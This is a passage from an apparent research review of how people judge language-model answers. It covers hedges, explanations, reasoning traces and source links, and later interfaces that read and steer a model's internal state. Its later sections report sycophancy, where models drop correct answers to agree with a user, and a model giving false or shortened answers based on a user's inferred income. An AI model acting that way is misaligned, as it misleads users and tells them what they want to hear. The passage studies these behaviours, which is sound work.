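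Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers process explanations shallowly and use length as a shortcut. That may be right, but longer explanations also contain more reasons, and the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the reasons. A reader who knows little about a subject could sensibly trust a claim more when it comes with several reasons than when it comes with none. But a language model can write several fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

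The hedged explanations also differed in content as well as tone, because the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure, and it gave reasons for doubt. One short explanation about two colliding carts began by doubting the correct answer, A, and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. A reader could have lost confidence in A because of that contradiction rather than the words "not sure". Only the versions without an explanation isolate the effect of the hedge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids the problem by changing individual words, such as "might" and "definitely", and checking that the edits don't affect length.

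Readers agreed only moderately about how much confidence the different versions deserved. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine combinations of hedge and length, then correlated these averages between pairs of people. The average correlation was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for the trivia.

### Matching wording to the model's confidence

Since hedges change what readers believe, a developer could choose the hedge according to the model's confidence $p$. Steyvers and colleagues propose a rule with two thresholds:

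$$s = \begin{cases} \text{not sure} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. The answer in the toy question had a probability of 0.46, so it would begin with "I am not sure".

The researchers simulated the effect of this rule instead of testing it on new readers. In the second experiment, each question had appeared about equally often with each hedge. They kept only the ratings where the hedge matched the rule, which would leave roughly a third of the data.

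| Model | Readers' AUC, default / matched | Readers' ECE, default / matched | Share of discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 / 0.694 | 0.264 / 0.150 | 65% |
| PaLM2 | 0.602 / 0.652 | 0.291 / 0.225 | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.593 / 0.689 | 0.165 / 0.111 | 51% |

These gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the gains. Across all the pairs of thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' average AUC was 0.649 and their average ECE was 0.203. Both are still better than with the default explanations, even though the averages include some poor choices of threshold.

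Length could also account for part of the improvement in ECE. These readers were too confident to begin with, and many of the matched ratings came from short explanations or none, which lower confidence. A further experiment with 81 people, which had no length conditions, makes this less of a concern. The models only rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure. With the same kind of selection, AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, and ECE was 0.158 and 0.195, respectively.

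A simulation can't show how readers would respond over time to wording that matched the model's confidence. These participants saw hedges unrelated to that confidence, so they couldn't learn that hedges were worth noticing. Better judgement of the model's answers also didn't make the participants' own answers more accurate. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with current models to measure the gap now.

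### Plain statements and learning from feedback

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when people can learn from experience. Participants played a game with an AI agent called Marvin, which answered questions about national capitals that few of them were likely to know. For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

In the first part, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. Readers therefore seem to treat an answer without a hedge as certain, which is a problem when models rarely hedge unless asked. The effect may differ in size for ordinary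 answers, though, because these participants had almost nothing else to judge by.

In the second part, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing. When Marvin always sounded sure of right answers and doubtful of wrong ones, participants made the better choice 97% of the time.

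For another group, Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. These participants made the better choice in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. For a third group, Marvin hedged on five right answers. They made the better choice in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. False confidence may therefore do more lasting damage than unnecessary doubt. The evidence is tentative because the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

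In the early rounds, the people who saw confident errors relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% of those answers were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but under the study's scoring, the participants relied on confident answers too little. A wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, so relying was the better choice whenever an answer was more than 50% likely to be right. A player who couldn't tell which of the confident answers were wrong would do best to rely on all of them. Whether 66% is good enough in real life depends on how serious a mistake would be.

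### First-person and impersonal hedges in medical search

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested hedges in a more realistic task. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers with links from a fictional search engine, which the researchers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four.

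One group saw no hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. The last group had no AI system.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
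|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges made none. But the two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other only in how much people wanted to use the system, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. Within each group, agreement fell more with impersonal hedges, from 84.7% on answers without a hedge to 70.9% on answers with one. First-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't significant.

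Because the hedges were random, participants couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. Accuracy probably rose because the hedges made participants less inclined to follow the system, which was right only half the time, while people without it got 74.2% of the questions right. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to less agreement with wrong answers in an exploratory analysis. If the system had been right 90% of the time, the same random hedges could easily have lowered accuracy by steering people away from correct answers.

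The hedges prompted some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The extra checking would be more valuable if the hedges appeared mainly on wrong answers.

People may not welcome hedges, even though hedges protect them. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated the system about as trustworthy as the group without hedges did, but were less inclined to use it. Zhou and colleagues found a similar dislike in data used to train a reward model, where human raters chose texts with hedges 9% less often than plain texts. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic phrases like "I'm certain".

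More recent work suggests that a hedge's effect depends on its context. In one preliminary experiment, hedges made people less likely to adopt an answer when its citation didn't match the content, but had little effect when it did. Zhou and colleagues tested only English phrases, and only on people in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about confident wording to other languages.

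### Which answers users question in real conversations

Participants in an experiment know they are there to judge answers, but most chatbot users are trying to get something done. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from the public collections ShareChat and WildChat and involved ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

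A language model labeled the users' messages as *checking* if they asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), *challenging* if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and *accepting* if they went on without doing either. Of the 368,644 messages that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% were checks or challenges.

The table shows how this varied with the answer's wording. Each figure is a ratio relative to accepting, adjusted for topic, length, model and position in the conversation. For example, if users checked 10 unhedged answers for every 70 they accepted, a ratio of 1.10 would mean they checked 11 hedged answers for every 70 they accepted.

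| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Reference to research, reports or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to check or confirm | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

All these associations are statistically distinguishable from 1 except the one between confident wording and checking. Hedges seem to matter much less here than in the experiments, and confident wording goes with slightly more challenges. But these cues were not randomly assigned. A model may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would query the answers anyway, and it may sound confident on subjects where users have strong views. The study also adjusts for length without reporting its effect, so it doesn't show whether users believe longer answers more outside the laboratory.

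Users' responses to hedging vary somewhat with their task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users were more likely to check a hedged answer (1.08) and less likely to challenge it (0.86). In these conversations, a hedge may prompt a useful question, or make users less inclined to object to an answer already expressed as uncertain.

Overall, the wording of an answer only weakly predicts what the user will do next. A statistical model that used only features of the answer predicted the type of reply with an AUC of 0.551. A model that used the topic and purpose of the first message and the position in the conversation reached 0.592. Checks and challenges were also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had rates above 70%.

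Answers often give users little they can use to check them. Biswas and Lin detected references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. A manual check suggested that about a third of the detected references were false alarms. Without those, references would still be about 16 times as common as web addresses. Some links may have appeared on users' screens but be missing from the released records.

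### What transcripts leave out

A user who accepts an answer in a transcript may not believe it. The user may have clicked a link, searched elsewhere or dropped the matter as unimportant, and the transcript wouldn't show it. Biswas and Lin also left out answers that received no reply, so they couldn't count people who believed the answer and left, or who gave up on it. They didn't establish which answers were correct, so they can't say whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

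One person reviewed 200 messages that the classifier marked as checking and 200 that it marked as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the classifier missed, or whether two people would label the messages the same way.

Asking users what they did fills only some of these gaps. In the medical search experiment, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may also have misreported their behavior.

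People also can't report errors they never noticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of users said they had met false but plausible answers. More than half of these users had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a sign that a well-written false answer lacks. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had ever received one, including a participant who wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Readers who fully believe an error won't object to it in a transcript or report it in a survey. To measure such errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and ask readers how much they believe each one, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

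## How explanations and visible reasoning affect error detection

A reader who sees the reasons for an answer could use them to catch a mistake. A sum that doesn't add up is a more specific warning than a hedge. But reasons can also simply make a reader more willing to agree. To separate these effects, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and compare how often they accept each:

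$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose readers accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when they see only the answers, and 75% and 65% when they also see reasons. The reasons make readers accept more answers, but $D$, the gap between the two rates, is still 10 points, so readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Extra agreement isn't always harmful. If a share $a$ of a model's answers is right, and reasons raise acceptance of all answers by $t$, the share of appropriate decisions changes by

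$$a\,t - (1-a)\,t = t\,(2a - 1)$$

A 15-point rise in agreement with right and wrong answers alike therefore adds 12 points to the accuracy of people's decisions when 90% of the answers are right, and nothing when half are. Experiments often use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and in those experiments reasons improve people's decisions only if they increase $D$.

### Explanations and links to sources

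In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Theta gave either the answer alone or the answer with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, a search engine based on language models.

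The first two columns of figures show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two follow from them.

| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | $D$ | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% |
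| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% |

$D$ is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answer was often the more intuitive one.

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but the difference was not reliable. Participants also seemed unable to judge the quality of the explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Theta's justification at 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less curious. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65.3% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 27.6% of those that came with one.

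Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't true of the links in every commercial system. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid much of the links' benefit on those answers.

Most participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and provided links, participants who clicked at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click. When Theta was wrong and provided no links, the figure was 19.5%. But participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

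### Contradictions and missing steps

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and so contained evidence of their own error. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half.

Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and an average of 73.2% of those with none. Contradictions seem to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect, but they lowered agreement only slightly below the level without an explanation. The comparison is tentative because contradictions occurred in only three questions and were not assigned at random.

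*Critical or Compliant?* tested such flaws more systematically by planting them. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the model with similar judgements.

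| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants caught most contradictions and invented details but overlooked most missing steps. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step isn't on the page, so a reader can notice it only by working out what the argument needs. Some participants may also have noticed a missing step but considered it too obvious to mention. Readers are likely to encounter this flaw often, because it was the most common one when the researchers examined unedited reasoning from six models.

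Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error. They did so in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "definitely", 47.0% with the original wording and 50.4% with hedges. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Agreement and trust hardly changed with the wording.

### Judging the reasoning by its conclusion

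Trust correlated much more strongly with whether participants agreed with the verdict (0.82) than with whether they reported an error (−0.45). This doesn't prove that agreement causes trust, since a person who likes or dislikes AI in general might give similar ratings on both scales. But the researchers also varied the verdict, so that it matched the human annotators' label for the situation in half of the cases and was the opposite in the other half.

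Participants trusted a model more when self-contradictory reasoning led to the annotators' verdict (3.10) than when sound reasoning led to the opposite verdict (1.97). This is evidence that people judge reasoning largely by its conclusion, and it is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers controlled both the flaw and the verdict.

The verdict also affected how often participants reported errors.

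| Reasoning | Reported an error, annotators' verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Seeing a verdict they were likely to reject made participants report more errors, but hardly improved their ability to recognise flawed reasoning. They also reported many more errors in sound reasoning. If we subtract those false alarms, the detection rate for contradictions is 51 points with the annotators' verdict and 55 with the opposite one. For missing steps, it is 27 and 21 points.

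A reader who knows that a conclusion is false can reasonably reject the argument for it without finding the flaw, because a valid argument from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. But someone who asks a model a question because they don't know the answer can't use this method.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They showed 125 people who had finished high school mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

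There were five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw its full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that another model had written afterwards, which argued only for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | $D$ |
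|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. Traces increased $D$ as much as two-sided explanations did, and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% for every other group, so all four kinds of reasons reduced it.

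The experiment is also too small to rank the kinds of reasons. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. Two-sided explanations appeared to do better than the bare answer, 54.2% against 46.9%, but that difference is barely more than one standard error. People accepted wrong answers most often when given one-sided arguments, as Kim and colleagues' results would suggest, but the increase was only 3.8 points.

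Participants also rated whether what they read helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the answer existed, and for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which the model had produced while reaching its answer. Like the carrying explanation for 36 + 59, the one-sided explanations were convincing but did not come from the process they described.

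This sense of understanding strongly predicted whether people accepted an answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%). Difficulty following a trace may therefore help users spot a wrong answer, but a trace that seems clear may be little evidence that the answer is right.

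### Different formats for the same reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning, with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every format, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly in all six. They then inserted one error into some of the reasoning traces and asked participants to find the faulty step.

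| Format | Preferred overall | Reported an error where none existed | Found the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

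The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors, and plain step-by-step reasoning was the best. But the most popular format led by only two people, 26% to 22%. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which format made errors easiest to detect, the most common choice was plain step-by-step reasoning, so their judgments were at least partly right.

The error rates also come from few responses. Each participant saw every format once in this task, sometimes with an error and sometimes without. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% could mean 2 responses out of 26, and one of 20.8% could mean 5 out of 24. Each participant saw six versions of the same problem, so they could also compare a faulty version with a sound one. Users normally see only one version, which would probably make errors harder to find.

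More structured formats made it slightly easier to see where the reasoning changed direction, but did not help participants agree on which step mattered most. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the key step was 0.11 for the template format and 0.30 for plain reasoning. Headings and plans can therefore organise an argument without showing readers which step to check.

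### The cost of checking

Some reasons help readers find errors, while others mainly persuade them. One account of this difference is that people check an answer only when checking takes little enough effort. Lim and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for this idea, and Fok and Weld (2024) for the related claim that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

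A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Suppose a reader thinks an answer has a chance $q$ of being wrong. A check would reveal the error with probability $d$, and catching it would save a loss $L$. Checking is worth its cost $c$ when

$$q\,d\,L > c$$

A check that would catch half of all errors is worth up to three minutes if the reader thinks the chance of an error is 20% and a missed error would waste 30 minutes. An explanation that cuts the check from five minutes to one would make it worthwhile.

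But the same explanation can make the answer seem more likely to be right. If it lowers $q$ from 20% to 5%, the check is worth only 45 seconds, and the reader will skip it even though it now takes one minute instead of five. An explanation therefore leads to more checking only if it reduces the effort of checking by a larger factor than it reduces the reader's doubt.

This helps to explain several of the results. A reader could test Theta's claim about Brazil by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph. When a wrong explanation was internally consistent, the reader needed outside information to check it, so the explanation made the answer more believable without making it easier to check. Links supplied that information, but participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked a link, compared with 1.08 minutes when they didn't. Missing steps also fit this account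 because they take more effort to notice.

Long reasoning traces are especially time-consuming to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that maps a trace and flags steps that may contain factual or logical errors. In a test on 13 traces, it found 80.1% of the faulty steps, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. At these rates, if a trace had 100 checkable steps and 10 errors, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 steps, of which 8 would be faulty. A reader who checked only those steps would have far fewer to inspect but would miss two errors. Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. With no comparison group, these ratings don't show that they found more errors than they would have by reading the text.

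### Where the cost account falls short

A check can fail even when it takes little effort. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened at least one link for a wrong answer still gave that answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. They may have skimmed the page, or read it with Theta's explanation in mind. In terms of the inequality, $d$ was low, and reducing $c$ further wouldn't have helped because these participants had already made the effort to check.

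The account also covers only errors that people miss. It doesn't explain why participants in *Critical or Compliant?* reported more errors in sound arguments when the annotators had rejected the verdict. Arguments for either verdict should take about the same effort to check, so the difference seems to come from what participants already believed about the situation.

The results on the exam problems also cast doubt on the idea that explanations help only people who can verify the answer. Among participants who said they couldn't solve the problem, 58.9% of judgements were correct with a long trace and 46.7% with only the answer. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance. But readers might also notice signs of trouble, such as repeated false starts, without being able to verify any of the steps.

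Even when a tool makes people more doubtful, they may not act on their doubt. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) describes an interface that splits a model's answers into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in research papers. It marks unsupported claims and points out relevant claims that the answer left out. The comparison interface had ordinary source links that opened the relevant passage. Twenty-six NASA researchers each used both interfaces to ask questions about four papers while editing drafts that a language model had written about those papers.

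The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft each participant changed:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the model fell from 4.22 with ordinary links to 3.68 with PaperTrail, a moderate effect (Cohen's $d$ = 0.44). Reliance did not differ significantly. It was 0.73 with links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, where 1 means the participant left the draft as it was.

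Part of the reason may be that checking with PaperTrail took effort. Participants rated it less usable than the ordinary links, and one called it "cluttered". They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system often responded slowly. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Editing also takes effort, and a reader who sees at a glance that a claim has no support may not have time to find out what the sentence should say.

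However, the result is weak evidence about whether PaperTrail helps people catch errors. Its annotations covered the model's answers to participants' questions, not the drafts they were editing. The reliance score also counts all edits equally, whether they fix a false claim or only improve the style. Someone who corrected the one serious error in a 300-word draft would have a score close to 1, almost the same as someone who had checked nothing.

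## Showing users readings of the model's internal state

The text a model writes, including its hedges, explanations and reasoning traces, can leave out information that researchers can find in its activations. An interface could show users some of this information by running probes during a conversation and displaying their readings beside the chat. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example called TalkTuner, built for Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat 13B. TalkTuner shows what the activations indicate about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These can affect the answer the user gets, but TalkTuner doesn't estimate whether that answer is right.

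### Reading and editing the model's picture of its user

The researchers had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of each kind. To take a reading, they add the start of a chatbot reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and apply a linear probe to the activation at the partial reply's final token. The best probes identified the right category in 94 to 98% of the synthetic conversations held out from training.

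The added sentence prompts the model for the attribute, so a reading shows what the model can infer about a user, which may be more than it uses when it answers a question about flights. To find out what it uses, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the activation at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence, and used the probes' weights to steer the model. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each, steering toward opposite categories such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right categories for 93 to 100% of the questions with the second set's weights, and for 80 to 93% with the first set's. The dashboard takes its readings from the first set and makes edits with the second, so a user who changes a value isn't adjusting exactly what the reading measured.

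Steering changed the model's factual claims as well as its tone. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. A user couldn't tell from that answer that the claim depended on a guess about their income. The researchers steered the model strongly, however, and the example doesn't show how often users would get such an answer without steering.

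Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. Nearly half found biased answers, mostly by changing a setting and comparing the results. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the model cut the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants would have missed these differences in a plain chat window, where each user sees only the answer written for them.

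A reading that was wrong about the user could still help explain the model's answers. The dashboard showed one man as female, which explained why the model kept suggesting dresses to him. Such a display helps users understand an answer only if it accurately shows how the model represents them, whether or not that representation is correct.

The study measured the first kind. After six turns, the readings matched participants' own reports of their age, gender and education 78% of the time, which surprised several of them. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64. If so, a dashboard that always showed "adult, female, college" would have been right 86% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the readings were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

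Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred their traits. That accuracy is a poor guide to whether its answers are right, since a model can infer someone's age correctly and still be wrong about flights to Hawaii. Five participants found the readings uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy, but most still wanted to see them, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7.

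### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Users also influence answers by stating what they believe. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama-3.1-8B and two other open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The study used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the user added something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

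They patched the last token's activation from the plain prompt into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the user's letter. If $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then $R$ is 0.5, so the patch undid half of the opinion's effect.

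In Llama, $R$ began to rise around layer 12. For comparison, the researchers stated no opinion and instead swapped the letters of two options, which also changes the letter the model should give. Patching that run had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the answer does and affects which answer the model retrieves.

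In Llama, a small set of attention heads, the units that move information from one token to another, carries the user's opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most important heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and when the user described an answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The heads therefore seem to carry the content of the opinion rather than just copy a letter.

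When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four heads in ten. Several of the other heads encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A display that warned users when their stated opinion was influencing the answer could therefore miss the pressure from a question like "Are you sure?" The study selected questions on which the model gave in, so it explains how sycophancy works in those cases but not how common it is.

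A warning would also need to distinguish sycophancy from sensible use of what the user says. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models are more likely to adopt a suggested wrong answer when its source is described as more accurate. On this view, sycophancy comes from giving the user's position too much weight, through the same process that lets a model learn from a document in its prompt. An active opinion signal might therefore mean either that the model is deferring to a mistaken user or that it is accepting a good correction.

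In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what a model assumes the user wants, such as reassurance or objective information. They trained probes on these assumptions and used the probes to steer the model, which changed how much it validated users who asked for personal advice. The effects on factual sycophancy were weaker and less consistent. The researchers suggest a dashboard where users could see and correct the assumptions. This might help someone who asks "was I in the wrong?" and wants an honest opinion.

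### A display of six personality traits

TalkTuner shows the model's representation of the user, whereas *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) displays the chatbot's traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The paper tests whether this display helps people judge how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaves.

For each trait, they wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment, and collected the model's replies to 40 situations. The trait vector $v$ is the difference in average activation between the two kinds of reply. The researchers then score a conversation from the activation $a$ at the final token of the prompt. A plain projection, $a \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert^2$, would give larger scores for larger activations, so they describe dividing by the length of both vectors:

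$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Each trait's score is a cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Because some traits cover a wider range than others, each score is rescaled by the most extreme values found in simulated conversations. A reading of 50% empathetic therefore means that the score is half the highest empathy score in those simulations.

To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 instructions per trait at ten levels of intensity. The intended level explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for every trait at layer 11, which they chose because it gave the best fit. This shows that the scores track the model's instructions, but not that they track its behavior, which can differ, for instance when a model refuses an instruction to be toxic.

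The experiment had 246 participants and two sessions. In each session, participants read the chatbot's instructions, rated how they expected it to behave on six traits from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes, and rated the traits again. In the first session, everyone saw only definitions of the traits. In the second, 81 people saw only the definitions again, 85 saw a static chart of the readings for the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a panel showing how a trait had changed.

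Karny and colleagues divided the ratings by ten and measured each participant's error as the distance from the readings:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the rating for trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the rescaled reading. The table compares people who saw either display with those who saw neither. The effect size $d$ is the difference in average error divided by the standard deviation, so a negative value favours the displays.

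| Participants' ratings | Readings used for comparison | Effect of a display ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Instructions only | −0.49 |
| After the chat | Instructions only | −0.34 |
| After the chat | Last turn | −0.35 |
| After the chat | Average over all turns | −0.36 |

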